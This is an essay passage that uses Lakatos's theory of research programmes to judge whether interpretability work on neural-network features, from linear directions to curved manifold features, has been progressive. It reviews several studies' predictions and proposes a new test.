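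Lakatos called a research programme progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the revisions only account for facts researchers already know. A single counterexample does not refute a programme, but a long series of revisions without new successes is a reason to abandon it.

Lakatos's account of research programmes describes research on features quite well. The hard core is the claim that networks compute with features whose vectors are added together. The protective belt includes assumptions about whether features line up with neurons, how many features there are, and how many dimensions each one has. When researchers found polysemantic neurons, they gave up the idea that each feature has its own neuron but kept the core.

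The move from single directions to curved features, or manifolds, is a harder case. It began as a way to accommodate circles that did not fit a one-dimensional account. Some would say this move revised nothing, because Olah's two requirements, addition and scaling, already allowed features with several dimensions. But then finding circles was not a success for the hypothesis either, since the hypothesis was equally compatible with straight lines.

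The view that features can be manifolds did lead to new predictions, with mixed results:

- If the weekday circle is one continuous feature, the points between two days should have intermediate effects. Gupta and colleagues found that the circle in Llama 3.1 8B behaved mostly like seven separate states.
- If autoencoders cover curved features with many narrow latents, large dictionaries should contain many active latents that point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues found little sign of this. Variation in a feature's intensity could explain the result, but they identified that exception in the same study.
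- If splitting comes partly from features with several dimensions, autoencoders with multidimensional units should split less. Dalili and Mahdavi's design did reduce absorption, but not only for features that are likely to be curved.

By Lakatos's standard, the move to manifolds was an improvement in one respect, because it made predictions that the older view did not. It is not yet clearly progressive, since the only success among these three predictions is partial and has other explanations. That could change if researchers predicted a shape before anyone had seen it. The circle of months that Prieto and colleagues traced to word statistics does not qualify, because other researchers had already found it in language models. Researchers could run a new test by choosing words whose arrangement nobody has examined, calculating the expected shape from how often the words occur together in a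 model's training data, and only then looking at the model's activations.
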